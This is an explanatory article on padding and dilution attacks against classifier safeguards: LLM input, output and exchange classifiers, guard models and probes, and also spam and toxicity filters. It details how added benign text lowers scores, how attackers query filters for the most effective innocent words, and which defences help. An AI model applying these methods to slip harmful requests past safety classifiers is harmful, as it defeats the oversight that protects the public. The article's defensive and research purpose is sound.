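# Padding and dilution attacks on classifier-based content safeguards

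## What content classifiers do and what padding changes

A content classifier is a program that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful. Email providers use classifiers to catch spam, websites use them to catch abusive comments, and companies that run large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) use them to keep people from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. Many classifiers give a whole text a single score, however long it is, and the operator blocks the text if the score is high enough. Someone trying to get harmful content through can leave it unchanged and surround it with benign text, called padding, in the hope of lowering the score. Dilution is the fall in the score as the harmful part becomes a smaller share of the text.

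### One request on its way through a safeguard

Suppose a user puts a 40-word request for help breaking into a company's network in the middle of ordinary code and documentation, for a total prompt length of 8,000 words. The padding reduces the harmful share, which is the length of the harmful passage divided by the length of the whole text, from 100% to 0.5%.

An input classifier reads the prompt first. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models. The classifier gives the prompt a score, and the system flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold that the operator chose in advance.

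The simplest response to a flagged prompt is to block it, but some operators do something milder. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes sending flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, so that the user still gets an answer but from a system that can do less damage. Operators can also escalate flagged prompts to a second classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system at Anthropic in which a classifier that uses little compute checks all traffic and passes whatever it flags to a more accurate one that uses more. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Padding is mainly a concern at the first stage, because the second classifier never receives what the first lets through.

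A prompt that scores below the threshold goes to the protected model, which is the language model the safeguards protect. This model may still refuse. If it starts to answer, an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a deployed example. For higher-risk uses, when patterns inside the model suggest that it is about to produce harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check runs, then either blocks the answer or resumes sending it. A fast classifier also picks out conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity, and a specially trained language model reads those and blocks the high-risk responses. Accounts that cross certain risk thresholds may get deeper automated review and, in some cases, human review.

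The harmful share depends on which text the classifier reads. If the model answers the request in 400 words, all of them harmful, an output classifier that reads only the answer reads no padding, and the harmful share is 100% again. But Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past such a classifier with answers that look innocent without the prompt. They replaced it with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together. This means it also reads the padding, so the harmful share falls to 440 words out of 8,400, or about 5%. The exchange classifier still did better in their tests with human attackers, with 2 high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against 13 in 695,000 for the older design. Those figures combine all kinds of attack, though, and the results for padding alone might be different.

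### Guard models, activation probes and their scores

Two kinds of classifier do most of this work around language models. Both read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

A guard model is a language model that developers have trained or prompted to label prompts or responses safe or unsafe. LlamaGuard 3, for instance, outputs the word "safe" or "unsafe", and the difference between the numbers the model assigns to the two words can serve as a score. Guard models are flexible, but running them on everything takes a lot of compute because each check runs a second language model.

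An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the activations of the model it protects, which are the numbers the model computes internally for each token. The simplest kind, a linear probe, scores each token by multiplying those numbers by learned weights and adding up the results. The protected model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports probes for Google's Gemini models that had a lower error rate than some language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the computing cost. Anthropic's current design uses a probe as the first stage for all traffic, and according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole system adds roughly 1% to computing costs.

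A probe produces one score per token, perhaps ten thousand for the prompt above, but the operator needs one score for the whole text. Pooling is the rule that combines the token scores into one. The term also covers combining the scores of chunks, which are contiguous pieces of a text that a classifier scores separately. Pooling can take the average score or the highest score, and padding affects these two rules very differently. A guard model usually has no separate pooling step. Instead, its attention mechanism plays a comparable role by determining how much each token contributes to the final label.

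Two rates describe how well a classifier works at a given threshold. Unsafe recall is the fraction of harmful texts that the classifier flags, and the miss rate is one minus that. The false alarm rate is the fraction of benign texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both unsafe recall and the false alarm rate, so an operator who wants fewer misses must accept more false alarms unless the classifier improves. Anthropic improved its biology classifier for Fable 5. It launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Anthropic reports about 85% fewer biology-related diversions to a weaker model in its testing.

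Because nearly all traffic is benign, operators tend to first choose a false alarm rate they can tolerate, then accept the recall that results. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that their classifiers would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. That rate still produces a thousand flags per million conversations. Padding only has to lower a prompt's score below the preset threshold, so a request that scores just above it can avoid the flag with a smaller drop than one that scores far above it.

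### The attacker's position

In a padding attack, the attacker can add text before the harmful passage, after it or on both sides, up to the maximum length the system accepts. The attacker leaves the passage's wording and order unchanged, and a person who read the passage alone would immediately recognise it as harmful.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested a situation close to this one. They took short passages that earlier safety benchmarks had labelled safe or unsafe and inserted each one, unaltered, into Wikipedia text. To keep the padding neutral, they discarded any Wikipedia text that at least one of several guard models marked unsafe. They varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Across 13 guard models, average unsafe recall fell from 76.04% at the shortest length to 25.10% at the longest. Padding is therefore a real concern for guard models in general, although the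 size of the drop varied greatly between models.

An attack that gets past the classifier succeeds only if the reader at the other end still takes in the harmful part. With spam, the reader is a person who has to find the advertisement among the innocent words. With a chatbot, it is the protected model, which has to find the request and answer it well, and long prompts can make this harder. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave multi-step tasks to agents (language models that use software tools) and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. Grok 4 Fast, which nominally accepts 2 million tokens, could no longer do even the benign tasks at 200,000. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 percentage points on benign tasks. An attacker using that much padding would have failed to get a useful answer from Grok 4 Fast, but would have lost little with DeepSeek-V3.1. Defenders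 would be unwise to rely on this effect, since these are models from 2025 and developers are working to make their models better at reading long texts.

### Problems that resemble padding

Dilution is easy to confuse with truncation because both let a long text containing a harmful passage through, but they need different fixes. A classifier can process only a limited number of tokens at once, and the software may cut off any text beyond that limit. A harmful passage in the missing part then gets no score. In dilution, the classifier processes the passage but still gives the text a low score.

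Chen and colleagues ran a control to help separate dilution from other effects of length. Instead of adding Wikipedia text, they filled each prompt with copies of the harmful passage, so the harmful share stayed at 100% at every length. Unsafe recall still fell from 85.41% to 67.50%, which they attributed to effects of length itself, such as limits on how much text a model can handle. This drop of about 18 percentage points compares with about 51 for the padded texts, so most of the drop in the padded texts seems to come from dilution.

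Splitting differs from padding because it changes the harmful part of the text. The attacker breaks a request into fragments that look benign individually, scatters them through a larger text and has the model reassemble them. Cunningham and colleagues call these reconstruction attacks. The larger text often looks like padding, so the two attacks get confused. A classifier that checked every passage separately would catch a padded request but could miss a split one, since no single passage contains anything harmful.

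Disguised wording changes the harmful part as well. The attacker has the model use code words, metaphors or some other encoding so that the words a classifier has learned to recognise never appear. This makes the task harder for the model, which must decode and encode while it works on the problem. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that combined splitting with disguise, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions dropped from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. Padding requires no decoding, so the model only has to find the request.

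Some tests combine these cases on purpose. The long-context test in *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on a guard model of the same name, covers harmful content that is sparse, spread over several places or intentionally obscured. This is sensible for a developer who wants to know whether a guard model can handle long text at all, but the developer could not tell from a low score whether dilution was the cause.

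The padding in these attacks is different from "padding tokens", which are special filler symbols that software adds to short inputs so that all the inputs a language model processes in one batch have the same length. The software should mask these tokens so that they do not affect the computation. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) deliberately left them unmasked to imitate a common programming error. Llama 3.1 8B refused most of a set of harmful prompts when fewer than 32 padding tokens preceded each one, but with 128 it gave harmful responses to 77.5% of them. Correct masking fixes this serious bug, and the result does not show what happens when someone surrounds a request with ordinary prose.

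A classifier missing a harmful request is a separate failure from the protected model agreeing to it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the company's layers against cyber misuse: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection. OpenAI tests the refusals with the classifiers switched off. Long contexts can also raise or lower a model's refusal rate. With up to 200,000 tokens of padding, Hadeliya and colleagues saw GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rise from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to half that or less. A padded request has to get past both the classifiers and the model's refusals to succeed, and measurements of one are poor evidence about the other.

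Classifiers differ widely in how they respond to padding. Kramár and colleagues placed harmful requests among whole code repositories, in prompts that could approach a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged its token scores missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of these long ones. Another probe, which combined its token scores differently, missed 3.03% of the same long prompts. Both probes read the activations of the same protected model and were trained only on short prompts.

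## Spam filters and the addition of innocent words

Email filters faced padding attacks about twenty years before guard models did. Many filters of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, which is simple enough that one can calculate by hand how each added word changes the score.

### How a naive Bayes filter adds up evidence

A naive Bayes filter learns from two collections of old mail, one of spam and one of legitimate messages. For every word, it compares how often the word occurs in each. A word nine times as common in spam has a likelihood ratio of 9, and a word half as common in spam has a likelihood ratio of 1/2. To score a new message, the filter takes the odds that any incoming message is spam and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each word in the message. This calculation is correct only if words occur independently of one another. They do not, which is why the filter is called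 naive, but such filters worked well anyway.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, give the score in essentially this form:

log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legitimate)]

Here P(wordᵢ | spam) is the probability that a spam message contains the word. The first term is the starting odds, and each word adds one term. A word's term is positive if the word is more common in spam, negative if it is more common in legitimate mail, and zero if it is equally common in both.

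Suppose half of all mail is spam, so that the first term is zero, and the filter flags any message that scores above zero. A message contains eight words that are each nine times as likely in spam as in legitimate mail. Each adds ln 9, or about 2.2, so the message scores +17.6, which means the odds that it is spam are 43 million to one. The spammer then appends innocent words that are each half as likely in spam as in legitimate mail. Each subtracts ln 2, or about 0.69. After 25 such words the score is +0.2, and the 26th lowers it to −0.4, so the filter lets the message through even though it still contains all eight spam words.

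A higher threshold makes the attack easier. If the filter only flags messages that are at least 90% likely to be spam, 23 innocent words are enough to bring the score below the required 2.2.

A word's contribution to the spam score does not depend on its position or the words around it, but filters differ in how they treat repetition. POPFile, an open-source filter, counts every occurrence of a word in a message, according to Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006). SpamBayes, another open-source filter, registers only whether the word is present, so padding needs many different innocent words to work against it.

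### Sums and averages

A filter could also average the word scores instead of adding them. With a threshold of zero, this would make no difference in the example, because the average is positive whenever the sum is. The two rules can give different results when the threshold is above zero and the padding is neutral. Adding twenty-six neutral words leaves the sum at +17.6 but lowers the average from 2.2 to 0.5. With a threshold of 1 on the average, ten neutral words would have been enough to get the message past the filter.

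An average therefore falls as the harmful share shrinks, even if the padding contains no evidence of innocence, whereas a sum falls only if the padding contains such evidence. The amount needed grows with the amount of spam. A message with 80 of the spam words would need 254 of the innocent ones. Padding can outweigh spam under both rules because both let a low-scoring word offset a high-scoring one, though a sum with no negative terms would not have this weakness. Guard models seem to respond to padding more like an average than a sum, since neutral Wikipedia text was enough to lower their recall in Chen and colleagues' test.

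### Graham's objection

Paul Graham's *A Plan for Spam* (2002) did much to popularise Bayesian filtering, and Graham doubted that padding would defeat it. His filter gave each word a spam probability between 0.01 and 0.99 and used only the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5. His follow-up, *Plan for Spam FAQ*, argued that neutral words could never compete with a word like "viagra", however many a spammer added. To outweigh incriminating words, the spammer would need words that are unusually common in the recipient's own legitimate mail, such as friends' nicknames or terms used at work. These words differ from person to person, and spammers have no way of discovering them.

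The claim about neutral words is correct, since they add nothing to the sum. The fifteen-word rule also protects against mildly innocent words. In the example above, the eight spam words fill eight of the fifteen places, leaving seven for innocent words. Those seven lower the score by 4.9 in total, to +12.7, and it stays there however many more the spammer adds, so the 26-word attack would fail against Graham's filter.

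But a strongly innocent word, with a probability of 0.01, subtracts 4.6, so four of them cancel the eight spam words. Fifteen would fill every place, and the spam words would no longer count. Graham published a spam that got through in roughly this way. By chance it contained "perl", "python" and the name of a friend of his. When his probabilities are converted to log odds, the three spam words add about 10 and the twelve innocent ones subtract about 45. Another spam in his appendix scored 0.9027 against a threshold of 0.9, and one more word as innocent as "sorry" (0.08) would have let it through.

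The objection therefore depends on spammers not knowing which words are strongly innocent. That is plausible for a filter trained on one person's mail, as Graham recommended, but much less so for a filter shared by millions of people, because one list of words then works against every user. The classifiers around chatbots are generally shared this way.

### Random words and common words

The first experiments gave conflicting results. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, recalls that when he added random words to a short spam in 2004, only 0.04% of the modified messages got past POPFile. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, had also seen little effect from random words, or from passages that spammers copied from books and news stories. The passages did not look like spam or much like his own mail, so they were close to neutral.

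Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, found that the effect of adding words to spam depended heavily on the filter. They took a very short spam message, an advertisement for spyware removal with a link, and added between 10 and 400 words, making 1,000 versions at each length. One set used random words from a dictionary, and the other used words from a list of common English words. They tested the messages on two filters trained on samples from the same 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages.

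SpamBayes sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure. It gave the original message the highest possible spam score. With 50 common words added, it labelled 16 of the 1,000 versions as spam and was unsure about the rest. With 100, it labelled 943 as legitimate, and with 200, all of them. Dictionary words were less effective. With 100 of them, SpamBayes was unsure about most versions, and even with 400 it labelled only 858 as legitimate. Training SpamBayes on the original spam helped a little, reducing the number labelled legitimate with 100 common words from 943 to 735.

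The other filter, CRM114, caught every version. Adding common words even tended to raise its spam score, and Wittel and Wu suggest that it scored some of the resulting word sequences as spam-like. This fits the filter's design, since, as Graham notes, CRM114 looks at patterns of several words. A random string of common words contains few of the phrases that occur in legitimate mail, so it gives such a filter little evidence that a message is innocent. Padding made of real sentences would be a harder test, but Wittel and Wu did not try it.

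The SpamBayes figures call for caution. The test message had very little header information, which Graham-Cumming points out most Bayesian filters rely on. SpamBayes also ignores words with spam probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, and a contributor to its developers' mailing list could not see why this had not excluded most common words. In *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a post on that list, Meyer (2004) reports a rerun in which 781 of 1,000 versions were labelled legitimate after 100 common words were added. His starting message scored only 0.93, so its score was easier to lower, but the weakness still seems to have been real.

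### Guessing good words and querying the filter

Lowd and Meek tested the attack on a much larger scale, using half a million messages labelled by Hotmail users. They trained one filter for all users, a case Graham's objection does not cover. They compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, now better known as logistic regression. Both add up one weight per word and compare the total with a threshold. Lowd and Meek set the thresholds to give each filter a 10% false alarm rate, then worked out how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

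Some of the attackers tested had no access to the filter and had to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them. Common English words worked, but it took around a thousand. The best guesses were words that are frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam, and an attacker can estimate both frequencies from public collections of text. Other attackers could send test messages to the filter and learn whether it blocked them. They either stopped at the first good words they found or kept searching for the best ones.

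| How the attacker chose the words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common English words | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words common in English but rare in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| First good words found by querying | 59 | 20 |
| Best good words found by querying | 29 | 9 |

The ranges reflect different sources of English text, such as news articles and online discussions. The first type of query attack took about 3,000 to 4,000 test messages, and the second took more than 60,000. Those numbers are large for one mailbox but small for a spammer who plans to send ten million messages.

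In a further test, Lowd and Meek added up to 100 words from the queried lists to each spam message, stopping as soon as the message got through. The naive Bayes filter let through 63% of the spam it had previously blocked when they used the list of first good words, and 87% when they used the list of best words. The maximum entropy filter let through more than 99% with either list.

The maximum entropy filter did worse against added words, even though it was more accurate on ordinary mail, with 31% fewer misses. It did worse because it gave some words very large weights. Maximum entropy adjusts all the weights together to separate the two classes as well as possible, whereas naive Bayes computes each word's weight separately from that word's own frequencies. Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that the typical blocked spam stood 1 point above the threshold. The most innocent word was then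 worth −0.13 in naive Bayes and −0.63 in maximum entropy, so an attacker needs at least eight words to get that spam past naive Bayes and at least two to get it past maximum entropy.

The average innocent word had nearly the same weight in the naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters, about −0.02. This helps explain why maximum entropy was not easier to beat by guessing, since guessing mostly finds words with middling weights, while querying can find those with extreme weights. Guessing is also better suited to naive Bayes because it compares a word's frequency in ordinary English with its frequency in spam, which is close to how that filter computes its weights. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words. The retrained filter was still easier than naive Bayes to beat by querying, and they expected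 an even stronger penalty to reduce accuracy on ordinary mail.

All of these attacks added lists of words. In 2005, Webb and colleagues instead combined spam with portions of legitimate messages, using either twice as much spam as legitimate text or the reverse. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) summarises their study. The accuracy of four filters, which had been as high as 98% on ordinary mail, fell to between 50% and 75%. Spam made up a third or two thirds of each message, far more than the 0.5% harmful share in the opening example of the 8,000-word prompt. Legitimate mail is much stronger padding than the book extracts Graham saw, because it is full of the words these filters have learned to treat as innocent.

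### Poisoning and retraining

Unlike the attacks described so far, which change only the message, poisoning changes the filter by getting messages into the mail it later learns from. Writers of the time often called both "Bayesian poisoning", but the two can have opposite effects.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, studied poisoning with SpamBayes. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains its filter on incoming mail and correctly labels the attacker's messages as spam. The attacker fills those messages with tens of thousands of ordinary words, which the filter then learns to associate with spam. With 101 such messages added to a training set of 10,000, SpamBayes misjudged so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from it. The messages were so long that about twice that number contained more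 than six times as many tokens as all the real mail together. This attack causes false alarms. Poisoning can also get spam delivered, but Graham-Cumming needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 additional spams through.

Retraining on padded spam is also the main defence that Lowd and Meek found. If a word occurs in 2% of legitimate messages and 1% of spam, it subtracts 0.69 from a message's sum. If spammers then use it as padding until it occurs in 4% of spam, the retrained filter adds 0.69 for the word instead, so the padding helps the filter catch spam. But the filter also adds 0.69 to the sum of every legitimate message that contains the word, which is the effect Nelson and colleagues exploited. The harm depends on how many ordinary words spammers use as padding.

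Lowd and Meek retrained both filters with 5,000 extra messages in which the spam contained good words, and copied these messages to give them more weight. The retrained filters blocked padded spam at a rate within about 1.5% of the original filters' rate for unpadded spam, and they did no worse on unpadded mail. Jorgensen and colleagues report that Webb and colleagues also improved their filters by training on an equal mix of normal and camouflaged messages.

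These results probably overstate how well retraining works, because Lowd and Meek appear to have used the same word lists before and after retraining. A real attacker would look for new words. Lowd and Meek say that retraining works if the filter can learn faster than spammers find new lists, which they "assume (and hope!)" it can. They were sceptical of the alternatives. If a filter looks for strings of unrelated words, the attacker can place the words in plausible paragraphs, and if it gives test messages inconsistent answers, the attacker can send more of them and average the results. Graham-Cumming advised giving spammers no feedback, for instance by not sending non-delivery reports. This stops attackers from querying the filter, but the guessed lists of 112 and 149 words needed no feedback. Jorgensen and colleagues changed the scoring instead, splitting each email into parts and flagging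 the whole email if any part looked like spam.

### Adding words to neural spam filters

More recent filters use neural networks, which can take word order and context into account. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, trained or fine-tuned six of them and compared several ways of changing messages. Before any attack, all six were between 97% and 99% accurate on a collection of spam and legitimate mail from the company Enron. Adding a legitimate-looking sentence to each spam message lowered the accuracy of five filters by 0.1 to 7.2 percentage points. The figures for the sixth contradict the paper's text. About half the test messages were spam, so the share of spam newly missed is roughly twice the drop in accuracy.

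Changing the existing words did far more damage. When Hotoğlu and colleagues replaced the words that most influenced the score with a symbol for "unknown word", the same five filters lost between 12 and 43 points. Inserting random characters into those words lowered performance by between 12 and 34 points. Replacing them with synonyms lowered it by no more than 3.5 points, partly because many of the words had no synonyms.

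This comparison is somewhat unfair to padding, because it adds only one sentence and a spammer could add fifty. Deleting or garbling the most incriminating words can also ruin the message, while padding leaves the advertisement intact. Hotoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify whether the altered message is still spam. The results do suggest that adding a small amount of innocent text is a weaker attack on these filters than damaging the harmful text itself.

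Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, report much larger effects from added words. They fine-tuned two older language models, GPT-2 and BERT, as spam filters, then added a fixed set of innocent words, or one or two sentences made from them, at different places in each spam message. On the Enron mail, the filters missed between 1% and 4% of spam without an attack. The miss rate rose to 100% when the added text came first and to between 27% and 53% when the text came after the first sentence, but stayed at or below about 5% when the text came at the end.

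Tang and Li attribute this pattern to the way language models use earlier text as context for later text. Truncation is a simpler explanation, because their filters processed only the first 32 tokens of each message. Text added at the start could push most or all of the spam past that limit, and text added at the end would often be cut off. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether GPT-2 or BERT would miss spam that they did process.

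The filters in Hotoğlu and colleagues' study lost the most accuracy on messages that a language model had written from scratch. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails, and five of the six filters classified fewer than half of the thousand correctly. The sixth, a version of BERT, classified 71% correctly. Some of the loss arose because the filters were trained on much older mail, so even the legitimate messages differed from their training data. But the result is also relevant to Graham's 2003 prediction that rewriting spam in less spammy language was the only trick likely to beat Bayesian filters. He thought spammers' software could not do this because "It would take AI to do that."

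## Toxicity classifiers on comments and longer documents

Toxicity classifiers flag abusive online comments, much as spam filters flag unwanted email. The best known is Perspective, a free service for websites that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. According to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, more than 1,000 partners have used Perspective, and it is used almost two billion times a day.

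### One label per comment

Jigsaw built Perspective from millions of comments on publishers' websites. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) reports that panels of ten people rated the comments on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". A comment counts as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version that was trained on 38 million labelled comments. Its main output is a single toxicity value between 0 and 1 for the whole text. In the first phase of training, it read at most 512 bytes at a time, or about 90 words of English.

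The raters do not mark which words made a comment toxic. A classifier could therefore correctly label a 15-word training comment containing a five-word insult either by averaging over all the words, a third of which are insulting, or by looking for the most insulting phrase. Both rules work on short comments, so training does little to favor either. In a 3,000-word article containing the same insult, the average is close to zero, while the worst phrase is as bad as before. A collection of short comments has almost no examples like this, so a classifier trained on it does not learn which rule to use for them.

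Some researchers avoid long texts. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) excluded comments longer than 300 characters because of known limitations of toxicity models. Others apply Perspective to text from language models, which *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) notes is outside its training domain of forum comments.

### Appending harmless words to hate speech

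In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) measured how padding affects such classifiers. They rebuilt seven hate speech classifiers from four earlier papers. Two were trained on comments by Wikipedia editors and took short sequences of characters as input, while the other five were trained on tweets and took words. The texts were short, with half the Wikipedia comments at 42 words or fewer and the tweets averaging about 20.

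The researchers appended 10 to 50 random words to each hateful text in the test data without changing the original text. In one condition, the words came from the 1,000 most common in a large collection of books, excluding function words such as "the". In the other, they were common words from the non-hateful texts in the classifier's own training data. The researchers measured performance by F1, which combines recall with precision (the fraction of flagged texts that are hateful) and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The last column shows F1 against common words after they retrained each classifier on data that included padded texts.

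| Classifier and training data | No padding | Common words | Non-hateful words | Common words, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on characters, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Small neural network on characters, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| CNN+GRU on words, hateful tweets | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| CNN+GRU on words, racist and sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
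| CNN+GRU on words, tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| LSTM on words, racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression on words, three classes of tweet | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

CNN+GRU and LSTM are neural networks that take word order into account. Suppose a classifier starts with recall and precision both at 75%, which gives an F1 of 0.75. Padding the hateful texts creates no new false alarms, so if F1 fell to 0.48, recall would have dropped to about 39%.

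Character-based classifiers were much more robust than word-based ones to the other attacks in the paper. Removing all spaces, for example, reduced every word-based classifier to an F1 of 0.01 or less, while the character-based ones kept F1 scores of 0.54 and 0.56. The character-based classifiers had no advantage against padding, which leaves the spelling and spacing of the hateful text intact. This comparison is rough, because the character-based classifiers were tested only on Wikipedia comments and the word-based ones only on tweets. Thirty extra words reduce the harmful share of a 20-word tweet to 40%, but that of a 42-word comment only to 58%.

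How much a classifier's score drops when common words are added seems to depend on both its design and its training data. Of the two classifiers trained on racist and sexist tweets, the CNN+GRU lost 0.12 and the LSTM lost 0.43. The same CNN+GRU design lost 0.51 when trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims.

### Why harmless words count as evidence

Gröndahl and colleagues argue that classifiers decide by "*prevalence* instead of *presence*". A text is hateful if any part of it is, but the classifier picks the class that is better represented in the text as a whole. Harmless words therefore count as evidence that the text is harmless, much as they do in spam filters.

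The three-class classifier provides some support for this. It sorted tweets into hateful, offensive but not hateful, and neither, and about three quarters of its data were in the offensive class. Padding barely affected it. If only the number of added words mattered, padding should have weakened this classifier too. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute the result to ordinary words rarely indicating offensive speech, so that adding them did little to move a hateful tweet into the offensive class, the main alternative. Words from the non-hateful training texts also did more damage than common words to every classifier, although the difference was only one or two points for the character-based ones.

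Even words outside a classifier's vocabulary can make text more likely to be classified as harmless. The CNN+GRU trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims had a small vocabulary and replaced every word outside it with an "unknown" symbol, which it had learned to associate with non-hateful text. This may partly explain why common English words degraded its performance so much.

The same kind of learning can make harmless words look toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that users found Perspective gave high scores to harmless comments that mentioned race, religion or gender. Most of the training comments with such words were toxic. The labels were mostly correct, according to *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020), but the model learned from the imbalance to treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity.

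Length alone does not seem to lower Perspective's scores. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) repeated toxic responses 25 times, and the scores rose slightly. In *Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection* (2018), repeating a comment raised its score from 0.77 to 0.82. Repetition keeps the harmful share of the text at 100%, so these results are consistent with scores falling only when other content is added.

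Gröndahl and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that enough added material can in principle force any text classifier to a given verdict. They note that a list of forbidden keywords does not have this weakness. Retraining also brought the LSTM's F1 against non-hateful words back up from 0.15 to 0.69 with no change to its design, which suggests that much of the weakness came from its training data. However, as with Lowd and Meek's retrained spam filters, the new padding came from the same source as the old.

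### Perspective's scores for a comment and its parts

The two attack papers provide little evidence about how padding affects Perspective. Hosseini and colleagues mainly changed spelling and punctuation, which lowered the scores of nine toxic phrases from 79–91% to 2–20%. When Gröndahl and colleagues tried the same changes a year later, the scores fell much less, apparently because Google had updated the model. Their own attack lowered all nine scores to 37% or less, but it both added a word and changed the spacing, and they did not report the effect of the added word alone.

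Perspective can score parts of a comment as well as the whole. Google's *commentanalyzer api*, the technical definition of the service, lists a summary score for the entire comment and optional span scores, each with a start and end position. Span scores are available only if the underlying model can produce them. A website that acted on the highest span score would be harder to fool with padding than one that used the summary score.

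Researchers have mostly used the summary score. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) did so for excerpts from web documents and called this standard practice. It also cut each text to 20 kilobytes, Perspective's limit, or around 3,500 words of English. Some researchers split long texts themselves. For example, *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) ran a different toxicity classifier on overlapping pieces of long peer reviews and kept the highest score.

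As of early December 2026, Perspective is due to close in a few weeks. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool.

### Language models searching for harmful sentences

General-purpose language models can read much longer texts than these classifiers, and users can ask them to point out the harmful parts. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested how well three small models do this: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Unlike the guard models that companies build for this job, these three were used without further training.

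The sentences came from IHC (hate speech), OffensEval (offensive language) and JigsawToxic (toxicity), three datasets made up mostly of social media posts and Wikipedia comments. The researchers first gave the models one sentence at a time and asked whether it was harmful. The table gives recall and precision in percent.

| Dataset | Sentences | Harmful | Llama 3 recall / precision | Qwen 2.5 recall / precision | Mistral recall / precision |
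|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHC | 21,480 | 38.1% | 89.1 / 47.8 | 70.5 / 58.6 | 90.0 / 49.0 |
| OffensEval | 13,240 | 33.2% | 89.4 / 43.3 | 77.3 / 54.7 | 84.5 / 47.7 |
| JigsawToxic | 119,675 | 10.8% | 98.4 / 28.4 | 94.5 / 47.3 | 97.5 / 28.5 |

The models usually missed few harmful sentences, but they flagged far too many harmless ones. For example, Llama 3 flagged 37% of the JigsawToxic sentences when only 11% were toxic.

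Ghorbanpour and Fraser then gave the models numbered lists of randomly chosen sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. To test dilution, they held the number of harmful sentences constant, at between 10 and 100, and added benign ones to make lists of 20 to 200 sentences. They tested 128 random lists per setting. As the number of benign sentences increased, Llama 3's recall and precision both fell on all three datasets. Qwen and Mistral also got gradually worse, although the researchers describe their precision as fairly steady.

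Adding sentences also makes the list longer, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of the harmful share from that of length. In another experiment, the researchers separated the two by fixing the length of the list at 600, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,000 tokens and varying the harmful share from 5% to 50%. Recall rose with the harmful share at every length and was lower in longer lists. Qwen and Mistral, which accept longer inputs, showed the same patterns at 15,000 and 30,000 tokens.

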